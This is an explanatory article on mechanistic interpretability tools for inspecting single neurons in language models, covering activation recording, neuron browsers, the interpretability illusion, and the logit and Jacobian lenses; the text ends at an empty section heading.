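# Tools for inspecting individual neurons in language models

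## What a neuron in a language model is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the predictions are good. Nobody decides in advance what a particular weight will do, so researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability study the trained network to try to work out what each part does. Neurons are an obvious part to start with, and researchers have built many tools for examining them individually or in groups.

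A neuron in a language model is a short piece of arithmetic, named after the biological cell. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a unit in the middle of one kind of block, the MLP block. Each unit outputs a single number, called the neuron's activation. Understanding where that number comes from and where it goes requires knowing the rough layout of a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models.

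### From tokens to a prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta that many neuron studies use, the vector has 4,096 entries. Each token position then has its own running vector of that length, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, where it stays unless a later block cancels it. At the end, the stream is the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added. The model multiplies this sum by a last matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher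 logits are more likely.

Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block. Attention moves information from one position to another. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's grammar with sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like". The next word should be "does", not "do", because the subject is "athlete", four words before "like". The model makes this prediction at the position of "like", and only attention can move the information that the subject is singular to that position.

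The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block takes the stream at one position, computes a result from that position only, and adds it to the stream at the same position. The neurons are inside these blocks, and each MLP block in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of them.

### What one neuron computes

An ordinary neuron has a read vector r, a write vector w, and a constant b. If x is the residual stream at the current position, after a normalisation step that brings it to a standard size, the neuron's activation is

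a = f(r·x + b)

and the neuron adds a times w to the stream. The dot product r·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, so it is large when x points in much the same direction as r. The function f is nonlinear. The classic choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone.

After training, a neuron's write vector is the same for every text, and only the amount added varies. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector (a vector added to the stream to push the model's output in some direction) whose strength depends on the context. The MLP block's output is the sum of what all its neurons add.

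Most recent models use a slightly more complicated unit, the gated neuron. It has two read vectors, the gate vector g and the up vector u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) lists Llama and OLMo among the models with this formula, while Google's Gemma models replace SiLU with the very similar GELU. Terms vary between papers. SiLU is also called Swish, and many authors write "in" and "out" for the up vector and the write vector. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) calls the gate and up vectors "readers" and the write vector the "writer", where reading means taking a dot product and writing means adding.

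For a large positive input, SiLU returns almost the input itself, and for a large negative input, it returns almost zero. In between, it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28 when the input is near −1.28. So a positive gate reading lets the up reading through, and a negative one blocks most of it.

### A gated neuron in numbers

Suppose the gate reading g·x is 2 and the up reading u·x is −1.5. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 1.76 × −1.5, or −2.64. If the gate reading is −3 instead, with the same up reading, SiLU(−3) is about −0.14 and the activation is about +0.21. The table also includes the cases where the up reading is positive.

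| Gate reading | SiLU of gate reading | Up reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −1.5 | −2.64 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 1.5 | −0.21 |
| −3 | −0.14 | −1.5 | 0.21 |

With a neuron's weights fixed, the sign and size of its activation determine which way it shifts the model's output and how far. Suppose that adding the write vector of a last-layer neuron once raises the score of "Monday" by 1 and lowers the score of "Friday" by 0.5, ignoring the final normalisation. With an activation of −2.64, the neuron adds −2.64 times that vector, so "Monday" loses 2.64 points and "Friday" gains 1.32. Scores turn into probabilities through an exponential, so this swing of almost 4 points shifts the odds between the two words by a factor of about 50 in favour of "Friday". With an activation of +0.21, "Monday" gains 0.21 and "Friday" loses 0.11, which shifts the odds towards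 "Monday" by a factor of less than 1.4.

An ordinary ReLU neuron can only add its write vector or do nothing, but a gated neuron can also subtract it just as strongly. Adding and subtracting may serve different purposes, so researchers speak of a neuron's two poles, which *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines as "each sign of a neuron's activation".

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the token "John", both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds its write vector with the sign flipped. Someone who looked at the write vector and forgot the sign would conclude that the neuron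 suppresses "John".

Which pole carries the plus sign is arbitrary, since only the product of the activation and the write vector has meaning. Gerstner and Schütze observe that flipping the signs of both the up vector and the write vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the activation also changes sign and the product stays the same.

Small activations from a closed gate can be meaningful. In *GLUScope*, which presents a tool for browsing gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B-0424. Its write vector points towards the word "again", and both its read vectors point away from it. They ran the model over about 20 million tokens. In 67.7% of cases the gate reading was positive and the up reading negative, and in the strongest of these the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both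 readings were positive, they found no pattern. In the 17.34% of cases where both readings were negative, the largest activations came where "again" was a plausible next word, for instance just after "once", and they made "again" slightly more likely. A tool that kept only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed this pattern.

Some evidence suggests that such cases matter. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) disputes the habit, inherited from ReLU, of treating the negative side of the nonlinear function as inert. In its experiments, removing the negative gate readings of a small set of neurons damaged the model's grammar. A control removal that did the same overall harm to the model's predictions left grammar largely intact and did more damage on tests of other abilities.

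### How many there are

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, for a total of 458,752 neurons and twice as many poles. Each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 numbers. Together, these vectors contain about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion weights, so a complete account of the neurons would cover most of the model, but not attention. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each, for a total of 442,368. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* has a page for each one.

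Some newer models divide their neurons into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Tigges and colleagues study, is one of these models. According to inneratom-ai, the experts it selects for a token contain 4,096 neurons in each layer, and a shared expert also runs on every token.

There are too many neurons, 458,752, for a person to inspect one by one. This is a large part of why these tools exist, and why so many of them use another language model to do the inspecting.

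### Why a neuron might be the right unit

A model's internal state is a list of numbers, but theory gives no reason to think that single entries of the residual stream mean anything. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that if one rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that interacts with it to match, the model would behave identically, because a dot product does not change when both vectors rotate together. Entry 1,000 of the rotated stream would be a mixture of the old entries, and nothing in the architecture favors the old entry 1,000 over the new one.

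This trick fails for neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. If two ReLU neurons have readings of 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the readings by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotation therefore changes what the network computes.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes that the architecture singles out like this a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for such axes. They argue that a privileged basis makes the network's features (the properties of the input that it represents) more likely to line up with single neurons, though the features may still lie in other directions. They add that without a privileged basis, it makes little sense to ask whether a single neuron is interpretable.

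It is therefore important to know which numbers a study examined. The 14,336 activations inside an MLP block lie along privileged axes, but the block's 4,096 outputs, which merge the neurons' contributions, do not. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they treated the block's outputs as "the neurons".

In trained models, the contrast with the residual stream is less sharp than in theory. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, starts from the finding that individual coordinates of the stream have special significance. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each dimension.

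### Why many researchers doubted it

Early interpretability work took neurons as its unit of analysis. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, link this to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which holds that the individual nerve cell is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. But researchers kept finding artificial neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which are called polysemantic neurons. The most famous one, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Tigges and colleagues note that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

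Polysemantic neurons make it harder to understand a network in the most direct way, which is to read its algorithm from its neurons and the connections between them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that this approach is promising if every neuron stands for one simple concept, but less so if neurons have no short description.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that very small networks can do something like this. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two, with some interference between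 them.

For example, five features can be represented by five arrows drawn from the centre of a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, its own arrow gives a reading of 1, its two neighbours give 0.31, and the other two give −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negatives with zero leaves only the right feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are both present with strength 1, each reads 0.19 and is removed, while the arrow between them reads 0.62 and remains, so the network's output indicates a single, wrong feature. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. A researcher who watched only the horizontal coordinate would see it move for all five features, with no indication of what they had in common.

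If language models do this on a large scale, most of their neurons should look like that coordinate. Superposition is still distinct from neurons responding to multiple concepts. Two concepts could lie along the diagonals between two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both concepts even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Superposition can also occur in vectors that have no privileged axes and hence no neurons.

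Shone and Dunlap list two more reasons why the field moved away from neurons. The way a model represents a concept appeared to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, also appeared to involve many neurons at once. Many researchers turned instead to units trained for interpretability, especially the features of sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Work in 2026 made neurons a competitive option again.

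### What one can ask about a neuron

To find what makes the "John" neuron fire, one runs the model over a lot of text and collects the passages where the neuron's activation is most extreme. What the neuron adds when it fires depends on its write vector and the sign of its activation, and one can study the vector without running any text. What makes the neuron fire need not resemble what it adds. For example, Shone and Dunlap report that an existing automatic description of when this neuron activates does not mention "John".

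Researchers also ask how to describe the neuron in words, and whether the description is good enough to predict the neuron's behaviour on new text. They can test what changes without the neuron by setting its activation to zero or to its average and running the model again. The remaining question is which neurons mattered for a particular output, such as which of the model's 458,752 neurons mattered when it wrote "John".

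## Recording activations and finding the texts that make a neuron fire

A neuron's top-activating examples are the passages on which its activation is most extreme. Collecting them is the most common way to study a neuron, and most tools show them on a separate page for each neuron. The procedure is simple, but it produces an enormous amount of data, and the excerpts are easy to misread.

### Attaching hooks

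A language model normally returns only its scores for the next token and discards its intermediate results, including neuron activations. To record a neuron's activation, researchers attach a hook, a small function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen point in its computation. The hook can copy the values at that point. It can also change them before the computation continues, which is how researchers ablate and steer neurons.

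A gated neuron has several values worth recording. TransformerLens, a widely used library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, calls the gate value "hook_pre", the up value "hook_pre_linear" and the final activation "hook_post". These names are the same across models, so one script can work on many of them, but someone has to add support for each new architecture. Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope on a modified copy of the library that could also load OLMo. The nnsight library works on a model's original code instead. The researcher refers to a module by its name in that code and asks for its input. For the last matrix in an MLP block, that input is the list of the layer's activations.

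Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded neuron activations in a model with 66 billion parameters on a single GPU by loading one layer at a time and leaving the rest in ordinary memory. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters.

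### Deciding what to keep

Llama-3.1-8B is a fairly small model, but it has 458,752 neurons. Storing all their activations over 10 billion tokens, at 2 bytes each, would take about 9.2 petabytes. Even a single text of 1,024 tokens would take up almost a gigabyte, so the tools keep extracts and discard the rest as they go.

The usual method is to keep a running list of each neuron's largest activations. The list has a fixed number of entries, say 16, each with an activation and a pointer to where it occurred in the corpus. When a new text produces an activation larger than the smallest on the list, the new entry replaces the smallest one. In GLUScope each text can appear only once per list, because otherwise a single odd document might fill the whole page. GLUScope keeps 16 lists of 16 entries for each neuron, for reasons given below. For a model of Llama's size, at 8 bytes an entry, the lists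 for the whole corpus would take just under a gigabyte, about as much space as the complete record of activations for one text.

A list of the texts with the most extreme activations leaves out what the neuron does on other texts. One can also keep a random sample of texts and sort it by activation to get examples from the lower ranges. OpenAI's neuron viewer, one of the tools Gerstner and Schütze survey, shows examples from several bands, from the top 0.1% of activations to the bottom 50%.

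The first token of a text needs special care. When Voita and colleagues searched for neurons that detect particular tokens, they excluded the marker that opens each text because, for many neurons, it accounted for most of the activations.

Running time is the other limit. GLUScope's corpus has just over 20 million tokens in 45,734 texts, a random subset of Dolma, the public collection on which OLMo was trained. Recording activations on it took about five days on one GPU. At that speed, 10 billion tokens would take almost seven years, although Gerstner and Schütze think more efficient code might have been possible. Once the excerpts exist, building a neuron's page takes less than a minute. The page shows summary statistics, followed by the excerpts, with each token coloured by the neuron's activation on it.

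### The browsers

With early tools, users chose the text themselves. *Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) is a library that runs in a programming notebook and records neuron activations in GPT-2, BERT or RoBERTa as the model processes that text. Because a passage activates thousands of neurons, Ecco can also compress their activity into a few shared patterns. When it reduced the first layer's activity on a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* to ten patterns, one corresponded to pronouns and others to the beginning, middle and end of the passage.

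Neuroscope, which Nanda put online in 2022, uses a corpus instead of a passage supplied by the user. The website has a page for each neuron in 25 models, showing the 20 texts that activate that neuron most. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) reports that the models trained on web text processed 9 billion tokens of it, so the 10 billion tokens in the storage calculation is realistic.

DeepDecipher let other programs query Neuroscope's data, along with automatic neuron descriptions written by GPT-4 and graphs produced by a method called Neuron to Graph. This method starts from a neuron's top examples and replaces earlier tokens to find out which of them the activation depends on. The graphs made it possible to search for neurons by token. In a small six-layer model, Garde and colleagues found seven neurons for "hello" and none for "hola", which fits a training set filtered for English.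 Of eight neurons for "apple", five responded to the company, two to the fruit, and one was ambiguous. At publication, the graphs existed only for that model, and the descriptions for two models.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data from OpenAI and Neuroscope. One early experiment asked the public to write the explanations. The site then became mainly a platform for sparse autoencoder features, and in February 2026 Gerstner and Schütze described it as not directly designed for exploring neurons. It has since returned to neurons. A post of 9 November 2026 in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million community explanations. The site's pages show a unit's top examples, the output tokens it promotes and how often it is active, and include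 a box for testing new text.

GLUScope was released in February 2026 to deal with gated neurons. Two of the four sign combinations of the gate and up readings produce a positive activation, so a single list of the largest positive activations mixes them together. GLUScope counts how often each combination occurs and keeps separate examples for each. Within each combination, it ranks texts separately by the gate reading, the gate reading after SiLU, the up reading and the final activation, which gives the 16 lists.

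The "again" neuron in OLMo's last layer shows why it is useful to separate examples by the signs of the gate and up readings. The neuron's gate and up vectors are very similar, so Gerstner and Schütze expected the two readings to mostly have the same sign, but the signs usually differ, and the activation goes as low as −5.12. When both readings are positive, the activation reaches 3.48, on "door" before "often", and the next strongest case is on the end of "volcanoes", before "body". The cases that concern "again" have both readings negative and never exceed 1.58, so an ordinary page of top examples would have shown "door" and "volcanoes" instead.

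Neuroscope and DeepDecipher cover GPT-2, Pythia and small research models. For more recent models, a reader can use the following sites.

| Browser | Models | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Nine models, 8.6 million neurons | Neuron collection announced on 9 November 2026 |
| GLUScope | OLMo-7B-0424 | Ready-made pages for selected neurons, downloadable data for all |
| Goodfire's neuron atlas | Published with a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Linked from the paper by Tigges and colleagues, 10 November 2026 |
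| *Neuron Persona Library* | Qwen3-8B, all 442,368 neurons | Has the model's replies when one neuron is pushed, not example texts |

### What surveys of whole models found

Researchers can also use these recordings to classify neurons in bulk. The two best-known surveys, from 2023 and 2024, cover models that are now old and have ordinary rather than gated neurons.

Voita and colleagues studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron is either active or outputs exactly zero. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were "dead", meaning they stayed at zero through more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia text, code, mathematics, law and other material. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. The researchers acknowledge that some of them may respond to something very rare. The finding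 does not carry over directly to gated neurons, which almost never output exactly zero.

Many of the live neurons in the early layers respond to single tokens. A neuron counted as a token detector if at most five tokens together explained at least 95% of its activations, and if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 such neurons, about 0.2% of its total. Most respond to variants of one word. For instance, a detector for "weather" also responds to "Weather", with or without a space in front.

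The "weather" neuron's output to the residual stream promotes likely next words such as "patterns" and "conditions" but, more surprisingly, suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors likewise suppress the tokens that trigger them. The model seems to remove the current word from the stream to make room for a prediction of the next one.

Other neurons respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the words are. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured how much knowing the position reveals about whether the neuron is active. If f is the share of all tokens on which the neuron is active, and f_p is its share at position p, the score is the average over positions of

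f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)).

A neuron that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second has f = 0.5 and scores log 2, or about 0.69. One that is active 60% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second scores only 0.02, below the cutoff of 0.05. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten position neurons together cover the whole text, and none is redundant. Larger models have less precise position neurons.

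The 350-million-parameter OPT is an exception, with no dead neurons and no comparable concentration of neurons on a few tokens. It also applies normalisation after each block, while the other models apply it before. An architectural choice made for reasons other than interpretability can apparently change how readable the neurons are.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested whether the same neurons appear when a model is trained again. They ran five copies of GPT-2, which differed only in their random starting weights, over 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public mixture of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most, and averaged these correlations. Because the best of many thousands of candidates will correlate somewhat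 by chance, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer and subtracted the resulting baseline. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium are universal, a little over 1%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Most universal neurons were easy to interpret. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word. Others respond to the previous token (for example, when it contains a comma), to position, to grammatical features such as negation and plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter on its own and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it.

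The other 95 to 99% of neurons may still be meaningful, because two copies of a model could both represent Canadian places but spread that representation across their neurons differently, and this test would miss it. But the survey suggests that a catalogue of one model's neurons will mostly not apply to another model, even when the two differ only in their starting weights.

### Extreme examples and ordinary behaviour

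Twenty texts from 9 billion tokens is one text for every 450 million tokens. A clear pattern among them is good evidence that the neuron responds strongly to that pattern, but much weaker evidence that it responds to nothing else. Garde and colleagues list this as a limitation of DeepDecipher, since all three of its data sources start from top examples.

How well the top examples represent a neuron depends on how its activations are distributed. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have a negative activation and occasionally a very positive one, so there is a natural threshold for saying that the neuron fires, and the top examples represent it fairly well. The activations of other neurons mostly follow a bell curve, in which about a third of tokens lie more than one standard deviation from the average and no gap separates them from the most extreme cases. The top examples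 from such a neuron cover only the far end of a continuous range, and the pattern they show may not hold in the rest of it.

Even an accurate account of when a neuron fires can suggest the wrong function. GPT-2 has neurons that lower the probability of a set of tokens, such as years. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that these neurons are active far more often when the next token is in the set. They suspect that the year neuron fires when a year is plausible but uncertain, and makes the model less confident. A reader who saw only top examples that continue with a year would naturally conclude that the neuron predicts years. To tell the two functions apart, one has to look at how the neuron's output changes the probabilities of the next token.

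### When the meaning changes with the corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known warning about the method in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked at unit 221 in the final layer of BERT, a Google model that turns sentences into vectors and does not write text. The sentences that activated the unit most differed between datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs, with the titles in quotation marks. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates and reported events, such as an air battle in September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each list looked coherent, and anyone who had seen only one would have felt confident about what the unit meant.

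To see how common this was, the researchers collected 624,712 sentences from four sources. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and recorded whether they saw a pattern. Some sets were the ten sentences that most activated a unit, some were the ten that most activated a random direction in BERT's vector space, and some were random sentences. The annotators knew which source a set came from, but not whether it was a top ten or random.

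| Sets of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit (25 sets) | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% |

So the patterns in the top examples were not entirely imagined, but they were not consistent across the four sources. Each unit showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

They give three causes. Each source covers such a narrow part of the language that a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's source from its vector. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. And people differ in how readily they find patterns. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

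Some units did carry a stable signal. The test sorted sentences into five equal bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single source, this happened for 23 to 30% of pairs of a unit and a word, where chance would give 1.7%. It happened in all four sources for only 1.9% of pairs, though chance would produce almost none. Most of the patterns found for a unit in one source therefore do not generalize to the others.

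The study examined the 768 entries of BERT's output vector for a special token at the start of each sentence, not MLP neurons. It is nevertheless often cited against neurons in general, and Shone and Dunlap include it among the observations that turned the field away from them. BERT's architecture gives much less reason to expect individual meaning from these entries than from the hidden units of an MLP block, so it is unsurprising that random directions did just as well. How strong the illusion is for MLP neurons remains an open question, though narrow corpora and annotators' readiness to see patterns would be problems for any unit.

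### Remedies

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Using a broad corpus partly does this, and Neuroscope and GLUScope both use text similar to what their models trained on. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) also checked neurons that predict one particular next token, and found that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of the Pile's component collections. This is reassuring but not a demanding standard, because two collections can be much alike, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise for a neuron that peaks only in one kind of text.

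Testing an explanation on all the recorded activations, not just the largest, is a better protection. The rule for token detectors does this by requiring the neuron to fire whenever the word appears and stay silent otherwise. Gurnee and colleagues used a more gradual test. They labelled every token according to a proposed explanation, such as "the previous token contains a comma", and computed the fraction of the variation in the neuron's activation that the label accounts for. The score is 1 if the activation is always 1 after a comma and 0 elsewhere, and about 0 if the label is unrelated to the activation. This method requires labelling the tokens automatically, which is easy for commas and hard for topics.

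Researchers can test an explanation that no simple rule can express by writing new text. If a unit seems to respond to song titles, for example, they can try a question about a song without its title, then a film title in quotation marks, and see which activates the unit. Neuron to Graph automates a narrow form of this test by swapping single tokens, and Neuronpedia's test box lets anyone do it by hand.

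## Reading a neuron's function from its weights

Collecting top-activating examples takes a lot of text, and the results depend on which text is used. A neuron's read and write vectors are the same for every text, and anyone who has downloaded an open model already has them. Multiplying a write vector by the model's token vectors gives a readable list of words, which is a prediction of what the neuron does when it fires. This prediction is useful for many neurons, but it tends to be worse in early layers and is misleading for a few neurons.

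### Keys and values

Most of these tools build on an idea from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They noticed that an MLP block has almost the same formula as a key-value memory, an older neural network design that stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key and a value. The memory compares its input with every key and returns a mixture of the values, with more of those whose keys match best. In an MLP block, the read vectors act as keys, the write vectors act as values, and the activations set how much of each value goes into the mixture. The only difference is that the older design makes these amounts add up to 1.

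This resemblance is only algebraic, so the researchers checked whether a trained model's keys and values mean anything. Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 ReLU neurons. For ten random neurons in each layer, graduate students read the 25 sentence openings that activated the neuron most. They found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the first nine layers, the patterns were mostly about wording, such as openings that end in "substitutes". Later layers had more patterns based on meaning, such as openings about television shows.

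To test the values, they multiplied each write vector by the model's output matrix, took the highest-scoring token, and checked whether it was the next word in the neuron's strongest example. In the first ten layers it almost never was. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but well above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. Some neurons matched far more often. One in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and 92% of its 50 strongest examples continue with "part", as in "owing in large part".

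A few neurons in late layers connect a recognisable context directly to a next word. Most follow no such simple rule, and their effects combine. In every layer, the top token of the block's whole output was not the top token of any single neuron at least 68% of the time.

### The logit lens

The logit lens multiplies an internal vector by the output matrix. Each token has a row e in that matrix, and the token's score for the neuron's write vector w is the dot product e·w. Sorting the vocabulary by score puts the tokens the neuron promotes at the top and those it suppresses at the bottom.

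Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a residual stream with three entries, and one neuron has the write vector w = (1, 0.5, 0). If we ignore the final normalisation, the neuron changes the logits as follows.

| Token | Row e | Score e·w | Change at activation 1.2 | Change at activation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (2, 1, 0) | 2.5 | +3.0 | −2.0 |
| tea | (2, 0, 0) | 2.0 | +2.4 | −1.6 |
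| law | (−1, 1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.4 |

At an activation of −0.8 the order reverses, so a gated neuron's list must be read twice, once from each end. The write vector doesn't show which end the model uses, and finding out requires either the read vectors or some recorded activations.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) calls e·w the static score, because it never changes, and calls the activation the dynamic coefficient. For the study, graduate students looked for patterns that covered at least four of a write vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens. In GPT-2, 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with similar statistics. In the model from the 2020 study, the figures were 55% and 23%. One GPT-2 vector's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda",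 "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

Still, most of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no pattern. The researchers think this understates how much the vectors encode, since the students saw words and word fragments without context. The students also looked at the outputs of whole blocks, which sum the contributions of many neurons and were harder to read than single neurons. Excluding punctuation and very common words, only 12% of the top tokens fitted a pattern in GPT-2 and 20% in the other model.

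These patterns appeared in every layer, unlike the match with next words. A neuron in the middle of the network can promote a coherent set of words without any of them being the next word, so finding such a set is weak evidence about what the model will output.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats a vector from layer 5 as if it went straight to the output, ignoring that later blocks take the neuron's output as input and add further vectors that depend on it. Geva and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they were "naïvely" assuming that all layers use the same coordinates, and suggested this as a reason for the poor results in early layers.

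The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures what later layers do on average and corrects for it. It comes from Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Fitting and using it takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and nudge one entry of the residual stream at some layer and position by a tiny amount.
2. Record how much each entry of the final layer's stream moves, at that position and at later ones, and divide by the size of the nudge. The results for all entries form a matrix called the Jacobian. In practice, backpropagation computes it without a separate run for each nudge.
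3. Average the Jacobians over positions and over many texts (Anthropic used 1,000) to get a single matrix J for the layer.
4. Multiply the vector of interest by J, then by the output matrix, and sort the tokens by score.

For a write vector w, the score of a token is e·(Jw). If J is the identity matrix, this is the same as the logit lens score.

In the three-token model, take a neuron in an early layer with w = (0, 0, 1). The logit lens gives every token a score of zero, because every token's row has a zero in its third entry. Suppose later neurons read the third entry of the stream, so that adding 0.01 to it raises the first entry of the final stream by 0.008 and the second by 0.004 on average. Then Jw begins (0.8, 0.4), and the scores are 2.0 for "coffee", 1.6 for "tea" and −0.4 for "law", so the neuron does promote drinks, but only through other neurons.

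The averaging separates a vector's general tendency from its use in one particular text. The Anthropic paper uses the lens mainly to read the residual stream of its Claude models, not neurons. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Midway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although the model wrote neither. The J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. The J-lens remains readable in earlier layers too, but its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third.

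*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes the J-lens as a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens that takes very little compute to use once it has been fitted. *Jacobian Lens*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers ready-made lenses for open models, which readers can also explore on Neuronpedia. Shone and Dunlap apply the J-lens to the write vectors of neurons, including the neuron that promotes "John".

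### What the average leaves out

A Jacobian averaged over many texts can misdescribe the model's behavior on every one of them. If a nudge raises the model's score for "bank" in half of the texts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average effect is zero. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out more generally that a Jacobian describes only small changes around one state of the model, and that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. The average also depends on which texts are used. Elie attaches this caveat to every result in *J-space, open models*, a set of experiments that an AI model largely ran and wrote up.

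*J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a small replication that compared how well the logit lens and the J-lens recovered the model's next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. At the first of these, the token's reported rank was 43 with the logit lens and 2,759 with the J-lens. This test suits the J-lens poorly, because the J-lens averages over later positions and is meant to show concepts that the model may never output. But the gap is large enough to be a reason to check the J-lens on a small model before relying on it there.

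For each token, the lens defines a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token. In the Anthropic paper, researchers also measured how strongly the next MLP block responds to these directions, compared with random ones. In the middle layers, the response to the lens directions was about ten times as strong. The response to single neurons' write vectors was no stronger than the response to random directions at any depth. Later blocks apparently don't amplify a typical neuron's write vector, so a short list of its top words may leave out much of what the neuron does. The lens is also limited to single tokens, and many concepts have names that take several.

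### Cleaner readings in early layers

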